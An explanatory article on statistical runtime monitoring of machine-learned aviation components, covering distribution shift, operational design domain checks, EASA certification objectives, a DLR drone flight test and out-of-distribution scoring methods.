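# Statistical monitoring of learned aviation models: detecting when a model operates outside the conditions it was validated for

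## What a monitor of a learned aviation model has to decide

Statistical monitoring of learned aviation models uses data gathered in operation to detect when a machine-learned component of an aircraft is outside the conditions in which its developers validated it. A learned model is a function that an algorithm fits to examples, whereas conventional avionics software follows rules written by engineers. Developers test a learned model before it flies, and the results hold for conditions like those of the tests. A monitor checks the model during operation and raises an alarm when nobody should rely on the model. It usually has no correct answer to compare with the model's output, because an aircraft with another trustworthy source of that answer would have little use for the model.

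### Three learned functions

A runway detector receives an image from a forward-facing camera during the approach and returns a box around the runway. Later stages find the runway's corners inside the box and compute the aircraft's position from them. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) provides a dataset for this task, mostly synthetic images with some hand-labelled footage of real landings. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) extends it to airports with several runways and to five sources of synthetic images. Its images cover the approach from 6,000 to 280 metres before the runway threshold, in good weather.

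TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline while it taxis. A camera on the right wing photographs the ground ahead. A neural network estimates from each image how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading is off, and a hand-written controller uses the two estimates to steer. Boeing requires the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

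ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Seven quantities describe an encounter: the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation, the distance and bearing of the intruder, its relative heading, the two speeds, and the last advisory the system gave. The output is "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and a wrong advisory could turn the aircraft towards the intruder. The designers computed the best advisory for every encounter on a fine grid and stored the results in tables, which were too big for the computers on board. According to Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the raw output of this computation takes hundreds of gigabytes, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018)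 therefore replaced the tables with small neural networks that approximate them. The version most researchers study has 45 networks.

### Why validation holds only for the conditions sampled

Write *f* for the model, *x* for an input, *y* for the right answer, and *P* for the distribution of the validation data. A test on independent samples from *P* estimates the error rate

R_P(f) = Pr[f(x) ≠ y], with (x, y) drawn from P.

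In operation, the number that matters is R_Q(f), where *Q* is the distribution the aircraft actually encounters. If *Q* equals *P*, the test result still applies. Otherwise, the test alone does not bound R_Q(f), however many samples it used.

Bougacha and colleagues trained detectors on one image source at a time, using five sources that shared a common set of approach scenarios. The detector trained only on images from the X-Plane flight simulator did well on X-Plane test images and poorly on test images from the other four sources. A developer who trained and validated only on X-Plane images would not have discovered this weakness.

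*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) reports more than 4,000 simulated runs of TaxiNet, each 30 seconds long, at random times between 6 am and 6 pm and in varied cloud and rain. Because the aircraft could start up to 8 metres off the centreline, the researchers relaxed the requirement so that it had ten seconds to come within 1.5 metres and then had to stay there. Only 55.2 per cent of runs met this requirement, and in 9.1 per cent the aircraft left the runway. The failing cases all passed when the controller received the true position instead of the network's estimate, so the network was at fault. It performed badly in early morning light, at an intersection that hid the runway markings, and on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow moved across the picture. Switching off shadows in the simulator fixed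 the afternoon failures. TaxiNet was a prototype not meant for deployment, so its failure rate is weak evidence about a certified product. The causes are more instructive because they are ordinary, and a developer who listed time of day and cloud cover as operating conditions could still overlook the shadow.

The collision-avoidance networks, by contrast, make errors inside the region they learned from. Engineers can count these errors because the table gives the intended answer at every grid point. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compares five of the 45 networks with the table. The networks agreed with it on 92 to 99 per cent of the points where the intended answer is "clear of conflict", but on only 57 to 70 per cent of those where it is a turn. Most of the table's entries are "clear of conflict", so a good average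 hides the errors on turns.

It is less clear how much these differences matter. A weak left turn in place of a strong one may still keep the aircraft apart, and *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* reported that the networks did as well as the table in simulation. Bak and Tran (2022) analysed whole encounters backwards from the collision and, even assuming perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight, concluded in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* that the networks were unsafe. Such an analysis can find encounters that a sample of simulations misses.

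### The kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the distributions of the validation data and the operational data. Since P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), either factor can change.

Covariate shift is a change in P(x) without a change in P(y | x). The inputs look different, but each one still has the same right answer. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a delivery drone that flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime images. When P(y | x) changes, the right answer for the same input changes. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) calls this real concept drift, as opposed to "virtual" drift, in which only the inputs change. For example, if a mechanic refits TaxiNet's camera two degrees off its old angle, the pictures look much as before, but each now corresponds to a different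 heading error.

A system that acts can also meet changed dynamics, in which the same action in the same state leads to different outcomes than before. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates disturbances that alter only what the system observes from those that alter the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), where *s* is the present state, *a* the action and *s′* the next state. For TaxiNet, ice on the taxiway would alter the transition probabilities.

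A monitor that checks only inputs cannot detect a change in P(y | x) if P(x) stays the same. A change in dynamics may be visible only in the sequence of images, with each image looking normal on its own. The baseline detectors in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021) therefore predict the next observations and treat a large prediction error as a sign of a change.

Shifts also differ in pace. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) lists four patterns. A sudden shift happens at one moment, such as when equipment fails. In a gradual shift, new conditions occur more often and old ones less often, such as when an airline moves its flights to new airports a few at a time. An incremental shift passes through intermediate stages, such as when a lens hazes over during months of service. A recurrent shift brings back past conditions, such as winter. To detect slow shifts, a monitor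 has to compare today's data with a fixed reference rather than with last week's data, because no single week looks very different from the one before.

An aircraft flies continuously, which complicates monitoring in two more ways. First, training sets mix images from many trips, but a single flight usually meets one kind of weather, so its images resemble one another. Sinha and colleagues point out that this correlation makes even a normal trip look shifted compared with the training data. Second, a model's errors can affect its later inputs. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) describes how a learned controller's mistake leads it to situations absent from its training examples, where it makes more mistakes. This can happen with TaxiNet, because a bad estimate steers the aircraft off the line and the next image shows the line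 from an odd angle. Fremont and colleagues found that extreme starting angles and large starting offsets caused failures. In ACAS Xu, the feedback is explicit because the last advisory is one of the seven inputs.

### The parts of a monitor

Nearly all statistical monitors have the same parts. A scoring rule gives each input, or the model's response to it, a single score, and a higher score is more suspect. Engineers choose a threshold by computing scores on a calibration set, which is data from validated conditions that they kept out of training. In operation, the monitor raises an alarm when the score, or a running sum of scores, passes the threshold, and the alarm triggers a response.

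Research has concentrated on the scoring rule. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, observe that most studies report measures averaged over all possible thresholds, which show that a good threshold exists but not that it can be found. A common method is to try every candidate threshold and keep the one that performs best on a chosen measure. When the researchers did this with the F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that were justified, the chosen threshold was so low in 116 of 864 experiments that the monitor rejected every test input. Most earlier work on choosing thresholds also assumes that operational data resemble the training data, although the monitor is meant to detect when they do not. Tuning the threshold on examples of the expected threat does not fully solve the problem, because developers who had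 such examples would normally add them to the training set.

A monitor that rarely raises an alarm on any one image can still raise many during a flight. If 1 per cent of validated images exceeded the alarm threshold, a monitor checking ten images a second would raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average. This is one reason to accumulate evidence over many images, although doing so delays the alarm.

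Each decision has one of four outcomes:

| | Monitor accepts | Monitor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is right** | normal service | availability cost |
| **Model is wrong** | residual hazard | safety gain |

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) measures the three quantities as shares of all inputs. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's error rate. The monitor does not change that rate, only how many of the errors reach the rest of the aircraft. Rejecting everything would reduce the residual hazard to zero but make the model useless.

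The usefulness of a rejection depends on the response, because an aircraft in motion always has to do something next. Sinha and colleagues warn that a drone that lands in response to an alarm must not come down on a busy road. A crew that loses the runway detector while still far from the runway can continue on other instruments or go around. Losing collision advice during an encounter with another aircraft leaves fewer options.

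### Seconds in flight, weeks across a fleet

An airliner on approach typically flies at 70 metres a second, so it covers the stretch in LARD 2.0 in about 80 seconds. To help during that approach, a monitor has to raise its alarm within a few seconds, using unlabelled data from one aircraft. The useful response to the alarm is to hand over to the pilot or to a simpler function.

Across a fleet, analysts can pool the same scores from many flights over weeks, look for causes such as a clouding lens or a difficult airport, and retrain the model or withdraw it. However, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) note in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies across all industries, that true labels are often unavailable in operation, so engineers use changes in the inputs or predictions as a proxy for accuracy. Aircraft can record data for people to label later, but they cannot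 store everything. Sinha and colleagues argue that saving data only after an accident or failure is not enough, because the system as a whole fails very rarely even if its learned parts err often.

Retraining can improve a model or make it worse. Fremont and colleagues raised TaxiNet's success rate from 55 to 82 per cent with a more varied training set of the same size, and to 86 per cent by also over-representing the difficult parts of the runway. When they instead continued training the 82 per cent version with extra images of the intersection, the rate fell to 73 per cent. A retrained model therefore needs new validation, and the monitor needs a new threshold if its score depends on the model.

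### Three regions that overlap

Three criteria could determine when a monitor should raise an alarm, and each defines a region of the input space.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of declared operating conditions that engineers designed the learned component for. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues describe the ODD by parameters such as altitude, wind, image brightness or sensor health, each with a permitted range and, where relevant, a distribution (*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*).

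An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the training data, but the boundary between the two is hard to place. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened a set of test photographs in steps. A classifier's accuracy fell from 94 to 80, 55 and 38 per cent, but there was no obvious step at which the photographs became OOD.

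Their own proposal starts from the model. If Ω(x) is the right answer for *x*, the scope of a model *f* is

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) },

and an input outside it is out-of-model-scope (OMS): this particular model gets it wrong, whether or not it resembles the training data. Another network for the same task would have another scope. The definition is exact, but checking it requires the right answer, so in flight a monitor can only guess at it.

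Now picture every possible camera image as a point on a sheet of paper, and draw an outline around each region. Dario and colleagues draw the training distribution wholly inside the ODD, because safety authorities recommend collecting training data to match the declared conditions. They present this as a simplification, and their own data show why: only 7,868 of the 12,212 LARD training images, 64 per cent, met the ODD they had specified. In practice all three outlines cross, and most of the resulting patches have real occupants:

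- Declared, familiar and wrong: the encounters in which ACAS Xu's table calls for a turn and the network disagrees.
- Declared, unfamiliar and wrong: runways from other image sources that the X-Plane detector missed, on approaches within the declared limits.
- Declared, unfamiliar and right: runways that a detector trained on one source still found in images from another. Rejecting these costs availability and gains no safety.
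- Undeclared and right: Bougacha and colleagues trained a detector only on runways inside their ODD, and it still found 4,632 of 8,178 runways in a margin just outside.

Whether an alarm is false depends on which boundary the monitor is meant to check, and engineers have taken four approaches. The first compares declared conditions, such as position, attitude or weather, with the ODD. The second compares inputs with the training data and rejects unfamiliar ones. The third looks for signs that the model is wrong, in its internal activations, its confidence or the consistency of its outputs. The fourth tracks the aircraft's path and intervenes when it nears a limit, regardless of the model's inputs. Sinha and colleagues give a reason to consider this last approach, noting that a drone that fails to see a distant bird is in less danger than one that fails to see a nearby tree.

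## First view: check the declared operating conditions

A flight manual states the speeds, weights and winds that engineers designed the aircraft for, and pilots stay within those limits rather than judging in flight whether the aircraft could exceed them. Many regulators and system engineers want to treat learned components the same way. Developers would declare the conditions they designed a component for, a monitor would measure those conditions with sensors that engineers already trust, and nobody would rely on the component once a measurement left its permitted range.

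This approach is attractive mainly because little can go wrong in the monitor itself. A rule such as "height above ground between 20 and 50 metres" only compares one number with two others and has no learned components, so engineers can verify it with the methods they use for other avionics software. They do not need a calibration set, because the declared conditions supply the thresholds. If the height comes from satellite navigation while the model uses a camera, a dirty lens that corrupts the model's input will not affect the monitor's.

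A pilot can also understand the alarm. "Height 62 metres, limit 50" shows what is wrong and how to correct it, and a climbing pilot can see the limit approaching. *Navigating the Runway*, Halldale's article on the planned European rules, reports a warning from the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, that an AI-based system at the limits of its ODD may stop responding or produce a fabricated answer without alerting the user.

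Even when every input passes the range checks, the error rate can differ from the one measured in validation, because R_P(f) also depends on how often each condition occurs. Suppose a detector misses 5 per cent of people from heights of 20 to 35 metres and 20 per cent from 35 to 50 metres. If the validation images are split evenly between the two bands, the measured miss rate is 12.5 per cent. An operator who always flies at 45 metres will trigger no range alarm, but the detector will miss 20 per cent of people.

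### EASA's monitoring objectives

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for checks on both ranges and distributions in its *Concept Paper* on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024). The paper covers Level 1 systems, which assist a human, and Level 2 systems, which work with one as a team. It is guidance for applicants preparing for approval, and EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects, but it is not yet a regulation.

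EASA defines an operational domain (OD) for the whole system and an operational design domain (ODD) for the learned component, which it calls the "AI/ML constituent". Developers can make the ODD narrower than the OD to keep the model where it performs well enough. In exceptional cases, they can give a parameter a wider range in the ODD than in the OD, if that improves the model. The ODD can also include parameters that matter only to the model, such as camera contrast or blur caused by vibration.

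Four objectives set out what the applicant should monitor:

| Objective | What the applicant should provide |
|---|---|
| DA-02 | Requirements for the constituent that include "ODD monitoring and performance monitoring", "detection of OoD input data" and data recording |
| EXP-05 | The ability to monitor that inputs are "within the specified ODD boundaries", in terms of both "range and distribution", where the constituent's performance "is guaranteed" |
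| EXP-06 | The ability to monitor that outputs are "within the specified operational AI/ML constituent performance boundaries" |
| EXP-07 | The ability to monitor that outputs are "within the specified operational level of confidence" |

DA-02 lists ODD monitoring and OOD detection as separate items, which suggests that EASA does not consider checking the declared conditions enough on its own. EXP-07 relies on another objective, EXP-04, which requires the system to indicate its confidence in each output.

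EXP-05's range check can work on a single measurement, but its distribution check needs many measurements, collected either over a long window in flight or from the records of many flights. EASA's objective EXP-08 adds the monitors' outputs to the data that the system must record, and one stated use of recorded data is to look for drift between the inputs seen in service and the original ODD assumptions.

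None of these objectives specifies an acceptable false-alarm rate, a detection delay or a statistical test. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that regulators have issued no guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives, and only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about the system into requirements for the model.

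### Rules and standards still in draft

EASA took the next step towards binding rules on 10 November 2025, when it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the EU's AI Act. According to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the public had three months to comment, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would connect the general framework to existing aviation regulations.

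EASA told Halldale that under the proposal organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. The proposal also covers how a system behaves on data from outside its intended operational domain. It does not allow a certified model to keep learning in service. The model can change only through a controlled update, so a monitor's threshold stays relevant until the next update.

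In June 2026 EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper and took comments until 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and knowledge. It also covers Level 3, or advanced automation, where the human may be far away or absent. Reinforcement learning and Level 3 both make the first view harder to apply. A controller trained by reinforcement learning depends on the aircraft's dynamics, which can change while every listed input stays in range. At Level 3, there may be no pilot to respond to an alarm.

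EASA still leaves much of the choice of monitoring methods to the applicant. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask how an applicant detects and manages performance degradation and data drift after deployment, but it does not prescribe how applicants should do this.

Industry is writing a more detailed standard. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, have worked on it jointly since 2019. EUROCAE calls it ED-324, and SAE calls it ARP6983. It is not yet published, and EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's web page, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. EUROCAE had earlier set a target of 31 December 2025, then moved it to June 2026. The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025),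 a presentation on the seventh draft.

The first issue of the standard will cover only models that learn offline from labelled examples and do not adapt in service. It will also go no higher than development assurance level C, the middle of five levels, so engineers could not use it for a function whose failure would be catastrophic. A report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. The presentation describes a process for developing and verifying a model but gives no specific requirements for an in-flight monitor. Engineers who want to build one can start from EASA's objectives, as a team at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) did.

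### A monitor for a landing site

Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, consider an air taxi that must not land while people are standing on the landing pad. A neural network takes images from a downward-facing camera and draws a box around each person. The researchers tested it on a six-rotor drone, with mannequins in place of people, and declared these limits:

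| Parameter | OD (the aircraft) | ODD (the detector) |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° |
| Position | one airfield | four overlapping zones on that airfield |

Each limit is a proxy for an effect on the image. A person covers fewer pixels from higher up, speed causes motion blur, and a tilted camera shows people from an unfamiliar angle. The position limits keep the background plain and similar across images. Torens and colleagues chose the values based on the available training data and engineering judgement.

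Even the simplest of these checks needs some calculation first. Satellite positioning gives height above a mathematical model of the Earth's shape, so the monitor subtracts the local ground elevation, taken from a stored map, to get height above the ground. The check therefore relies on the map as well as the sensor, and an error in the map shifts the effective limit.

Height, speed, angle and position do not show whether an image is dark or blurred, so a second part of the monitor computes four properties of each image, all scaled from 0 to 1. The researchers chose these properties after interviewing experts on machine perception.

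- Brightness is the average grey value of the pixels, divided by 255.
- Saturation is the average strength of colour, also divided by 255. Haze tends to lower it.
- Entropy is H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), where p(i) is the share of pixels with grey value *i*, divided by its maximum of 8. A low-contrast image uses few grey values and so has low entropy.
- The edge value is the share of pixels that remain bright after a Laplace filter, which picks out abrupt changes in brightness.

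Fixed limits on these values remove very dark or very blurred images. For a finer check, the researchers compute each property for every training image and fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, to the results. They then set a cut-off at a quantile beyond which there are too few training images to trust the network.

With four properties, the monitor needs a rule for combining them. It could reject an image that fails on any one property. If each cut-off excluded 1 per cent of validated images and the properties were independent, this rule would reject 1 − 0.99⁴ of them, or 3.9 per cent. It would still miss odd combinations of ordinary values. Torens and colleagues therefore also use the Mahalanobis distance,

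D(v) = √((v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ)),

where *v* holds the four properties of the new image, *μ* their averages over the training images and *Σ* their covariance matrix, which records how they vary together.

For example, if the distance uses only brightness and entropy, and these have a correlation of 0.8 in the training images, an image 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 1.6. An image 1.5 standard deviations above average in brightness and 1.5 below in entropy, such as a view of sunlit fog, has a distance of 4.7, although neither value is unusual by itself. A lower cut-off on the distance filters out more doubtful images but leaves the aircraft without a detector more often. Learned novelty scores can use the same distance on features that a network computes, but the results are harder to explain to a pilot.

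A safety switch treats a detection as trustworthy only if the flight parameters and the image properties both pass. In the proposed design, a rejected image turns on a warning light, and a counter summarizes the results from the last 30 seconds. The pilot always sees the camera image and can look for people without the network.

### What the flight test measured

In October 2022 the team made 12 flights over the same waypoints and recorded 6,993 images. Six flights stayed within the limits on height, speed and angle. The other six each broke at least one limit, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera 45 degrees. The team picked 587 images at random and labelled the 684 mannequins in them by hand. They counted a detection as correct if the overlap between its box and the hand-drawn one was at least half of the area the two boxes covered together.

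| Images scored | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All labelled images | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Only those within the limits | 0.96 | 0.87 |

Precision is the share of detections that were really mannequins, and recall is the share of mannequins that the detector found. The filter used for the second row relied only on height, angle and speed. Torens and colleagues give no such figures for the beta cut-offs or the Mahalanobis distance, so there is much less evidence for the more statistical part of the monitor.

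The large gain supports the claim that declared conditions can predict where a detector works, but it is weaker evidence for where the limits should be. Most of the flights outside the ODD were far outside it, and none had a planned height of 55 metres or a planned camera angle of 15 degrees. The flights inside the ODD all had a planned speed of 5 metres a second, so they did little to test the upper half of the permitted speed range.

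Torens and colleagues also do not report how many correct detections the filter discarded, but their figures allow a rough lower bound on how much it removed. Recall was 0.87 inside the limits and 0.51 overall, so the accepted images can have contained at most 0.51/0.87, or 59 per cent, of the mannequins. That maximum assumes the detector found none of the others. The filter must therefore have removed images containing at least about 40 per cent of the mannequins. It would remove fewer in normal operations, because the team left the ODD on purpose.

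Inside the limits, the detector still missed 13 per cent of the mannequins, which is the more worrying figure for a landing system. A check on height, angle and speed cannot reduce this residual hazard, because all three were already within limits. The network can process up to 15 images a second, so a hovering aircraft gets many chances to spot a person, but successive images are alike, and whatever hid someone in one may well hide them in the next.

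The last flight tested a sensor fault. The team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens and flew at 40 metres and 5 metres a second with the camera vertical, which met all three limits. Brightness, saturation and entropy were much the same as on the other flights. But the edge value was at most 0.01 with the tape on and at least 0.1 in the comparison images, so any threshold between those values would have separated the two sets perfectly.

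This is a good result for image-property monitors, but the test was easy. Three layers of tape make a heavy blur, and all the flights took place over one airfield in good daylight. A light film of dirt could leave the edge value well above 0.1, and a smooth surface could lower it without any blur. The researchers also did not report the detector's accuracy on the taped images, so the test shows that this monitor can identify blur but not how much blur the detector can tolerate.

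All these scores come from recorded images, and the monitor was not connected to the autopilot. The experiment therefore did not measure detection delay, mean time between false alarms or how a pilot would respond. If an aircraft hovered near the 50-metre limit, the monitor might accept and reject its detector many times a minute. Torens and colleagues also ask whether the model may be used again after the aircraft returns to the ODD. If it may not, the aircraft loses the function for the rest of the flight after a single brief excursion. For the switching architecture, they refer to ASTM F3269, a standard practice for run-time assurance, but it leaves the choice of thresholds to the designer. A certified version would also need independent hardware for the model and the monitor, which the experiment did not include.

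### Unlisted conditions, combinations and coverage

A monitor of declared conditions can check only the conditions that somebody listed. It is easy to leave out a condition such as TaxiNet's shadow, and the DLR team would have missed the taped lens if it had measured only brightness, saturation and entropy. EASA relies mainly on review, in which specialists in the wider system and in the learned component should both examine the listed parameters, their ranges and their dependencies. Data recorded in service can then reveal conditions that the reviewers missed, although this helps later flights more than the one that first met the condition.

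Some conditions that people can easily name are hard to measure. EASA accepts that computer vision needs some parameters that people define by meaning, such as the weather or the period of the year. No ordinary aircraft instrument can detect that an intersection has hidden the runway markings. A monitor might need a second learned model to recognise this, and it would then no longer be a simple rule applied to a trusted sensor. Sensors can also fail. An altimeter stuck at 40 metres satisfies the DLR limits whatever the aircraft's actual height, but engineers can use the familiar remedy of comparing several independent sensors.

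Separate ranges also don't account for how conditions combine. Many cameras lengthen their exposure in dim light, and a person's image smears over a distance equal to the aircraft's speed multiplied by the exposure time. At 10 metres a second, a 2-millisecond exposure smears the image over 2 centimetres of ground, while a 20-millisecond exposure smears it over 20 centimetres, roughly the width of a head. That speed and a dim evening might each be acceptable alone but not together. EASA's definition of the ODD allows the range of one parameter to depend on the value of another, so the engineers could limit the product of speed and exposure time. They would still have to know that the two interact, and the Mahalanobis distance in the DLR monitor would not reveal this, because it combines the four image properties but leaves out speed.

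The problem of coverage is harder to fix. A range check treats every combination inside the limits as validated, including combinations that no test ever sampled. Dividing height, speed, camera angle and the four image properties into ten intervals each gives ten million combinations, and the 6,993 images from the flight test could fall into at most 0.07 per cent of them. Some combinations are physically impossible, which reduces the number that need testing, but it isn't safe to assume that most are.

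Developers can settle for covering every pair of parameters. Seven parameters form 21 pairs, and with ten intervals per parameter, that gives 2,100 combinations, which is manageable to test. This approach would probably have revealed TaxiNet's shadow problem, because testing every combination of cloud cover and time of day would have included clear afternoons. The developers could then have fixed the network or excluded those hours from the ODD. Testing pairs could still miss a failure that needs three conditions at once.

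Another response is to use data to help define the declared conditions. Kaakai and colleagues contrast their data-centric method with the practice for self-driving cars, where developers usually build the ODD from scenarios. They sort the data a model can receive in operation into categories, which they use to decide what the model must handle and what the surrounding system must handle. EASA similarly expects developers to revise the ODD in several rounds, and suggests they could stop once the model meets its performance requirements.

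An ODD made in this way is based on evidence, but it is a weaker check on that evidence. If developers set the limits to fit the images they have, the limits cannot reveal conditions that the aircraft will meet but the images lack. The DLR height range is a partial example, since the team set out to collect images from 20 to 50 metres and the monitor then holds the aircraft to the same heights. The declared conditions have become a short summary of the training data, and an engineer might reasonably ask why the monitor should not compare new images with the training data directly.

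## Second view: detect inputs unlike the training data

Many machine-learning researchers would say that a monitor should detect inputs unlike the training data, because training did nothing to make the model's answers correct where it had no examples. Nobody can list every condition that affects a camera image, but a training set records the conditions the model learned from, including those that no engineer thought to name. If no training picture shows the aircraft's shadow lying across the centreline, a monitor that compares new pictures with the training set can react to the shadow even if nobody listed it.

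The idea of distrusting a network where its training data are sparse is older than deep learning. In *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, a Jet Propulsion Laboratory paper from the early 1990s, Smyth applied novelty detection to fault monitoring, where training data may not cover every possible fault. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) identified novel inputs as an important source of error in trained networks and tested a measure of novelty on monitoring oil flow in pipelines.

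EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight software, studied the idea for aviation in a joint project from July 2020 to May 2021. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a network that finds other aircraft in camera images. It suggests checking declared parameters such as altitude and time of day, then image measurements such as brightness and contrast, and finally using a learned "distribution discriminator". It describes the discriminator as harder to interpret than a list of parameters, but more powerful and less subject to human bias.

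They also warn that when software brightens a dark image to a standard level, the image will pass a simple brightness check even though the detail lost in the dark is still missing. For safety, they want developers to assign a high assurance level to the network, its tracking software and the out-of-distribution monitor together. This removes an advantage of the first view, in which the monitor was simple enough for ordinary verification.

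### From an image to a list of features

A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers. Comparing images pixel by pixel works badly because moving a runway slightly to the left changes thousands of those numbers without changing the scene. Most monitors therefore start with a function π that reduces each image to a much shorter list of features.

Cima and colleagues explain that this step makes the evidence one-sided. If the features of new images are distributed differently from those of the training images, the images themselves must also differ in distribution. But the images may still differ in something that π discards, even if the feature distributions match.

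The DLR monitor uses a hand-made π consisting of four image properties. More commonly, π consists of the values just before a trained network's output layer, of which the widely used ResNet18 has 512. If that network is the monitored model itself, unusual values may come from an unusual image or from the model mishandling an ordinary one. Dario and colleagues would therefore class a score based on these values as a check for model errors. Using a separate network avoids the ambiguity but takes extra computing time.

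### Distance to the training features

The Mahalanobis distance from the DLR monitor works on learned features as well. Write *z* = π(x) for the features of a new image. For a classifier, *Learning After Model Deployment* (2025) computes a mean μ_c for each class *c* and one covariance matrix Σ for all of them, and relies on the class whose mean is nearest:

s(x) = min_c √((z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)).

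A runway detector has one class, so it needs only one mean. With 512 features, the covariance matrix Σ has 131,328 distinct entries, too many to estimate well from a small training set.

A nearest-neighbour score avoids any assumption about the shape of the data. It is the average distance from *z* to the *k* closest training features:

s(x) = (1/k) · Σⱼ ‖z − z₍ⱼ₎‖, for j = 1 to k,

where z₍ⱼ₎ is the *j*-th closest.

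Mahalanobis distance and the nearest-neighbour score can disagree badly. Suppose one feature separates day from night, with half the training images between −4 and −2 and the other half between 2 and 4. An image taken at dusk, with a value of 0, sits exactly at the mean, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero, the score that marks an input as most familiar. The nearest-neighbour score shows that the image is unusual, because no training image lies within 2 of it.

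The nearest-neighbour monitor has to store its training data on board. At 512 by 512 pixels, 12,212 images (the size of the LARD training set) take up 9.6 gigabytes, far more than a flight management computer can hold. Memory is a weaker objection if π first reduces each image to 512 features, because at four bytes per feature the whole set takes up only 25 megabytes.

The choice of features may matter more than the choice of distance. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) tested both scores on surveillance video, using features from networks trained elsewhere. It measured the AUC, the chance that a random abnormal frame scores higher than a random normal one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the normal footage and the test footage came from the same dataset, the nearest-neighbour score reached 0.707 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.704. When they came from different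 datasets, the AUCs fell to 0.505 and 0.497. The features mostly described the particular scene, and neither distance could recover information the features lacked. The footage was not aerial, but a monitor fitted to data from a few airports could have the same problem at a new one.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network in two halves. The encoder *e* compresses an image to a short code, and the decoder *d* rebuilds the image from the code. Developers train both on familiar images, in the hope that unfamiliar ones will come out badly, and use the error as the score:

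s(x) = ‖x − d(e(x))‖².

Monitoring an autoencoder's reconstruction error requires no labels and no stored training set. But training doesn't ensure that the autoencoder will reconstruct unfamiliar images poorly. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for monitors of reinforcement-learning systems, warns that expressive autoencoders sometimes reconstruct out-of-distribution inputs with low error. Fog is a worrying case for a landing camera because a smooth grey image has little detail and may be easier to reconstruct than a clear view of an airport.

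*Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) also found that reconstruction error was not enough by itself. It added the distance between the image's code and the codes of the training data, which can flag an image that the decoder rebuilds well but whose code is unusual.

### Likelihood, and how it failed

A generative model learns a probability density p(x; θ) over whole images. Developers choose the parameters θ that maximise the sum of log p(x; θ) over the training images, and the monitor uses

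s(x) = −log p(x; θ).

In principle, this is the most direct version of the second view, because a low density means that images like *x* were rare in training. Some generative models can compute the density exactly, so the monitor would not need a hand-picked distance.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this on easy cases in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers. They report scores in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower score means a higher likelihood. New photographs of animals and vehicles averaged 3.464 and house numbers averaged 2.389, so the model assigned much higher likelihoods to house numbers than to the kind of image it was trained on. Each image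 has 3,072 values, so the typical density of a house number is about 2³³⁰⁰ times higher.

The same thing happened when a model trained on pictures of clothing was tested on handwritten digits, and it also happened with two other families of generative model. Averaging five Glow models barely changed the result. The reverse test worked as hoped, with a model trained on house numbers not assigning higher likelihood to the animals and vehicles. Images of a single flat colour got the highest likelihood of all.

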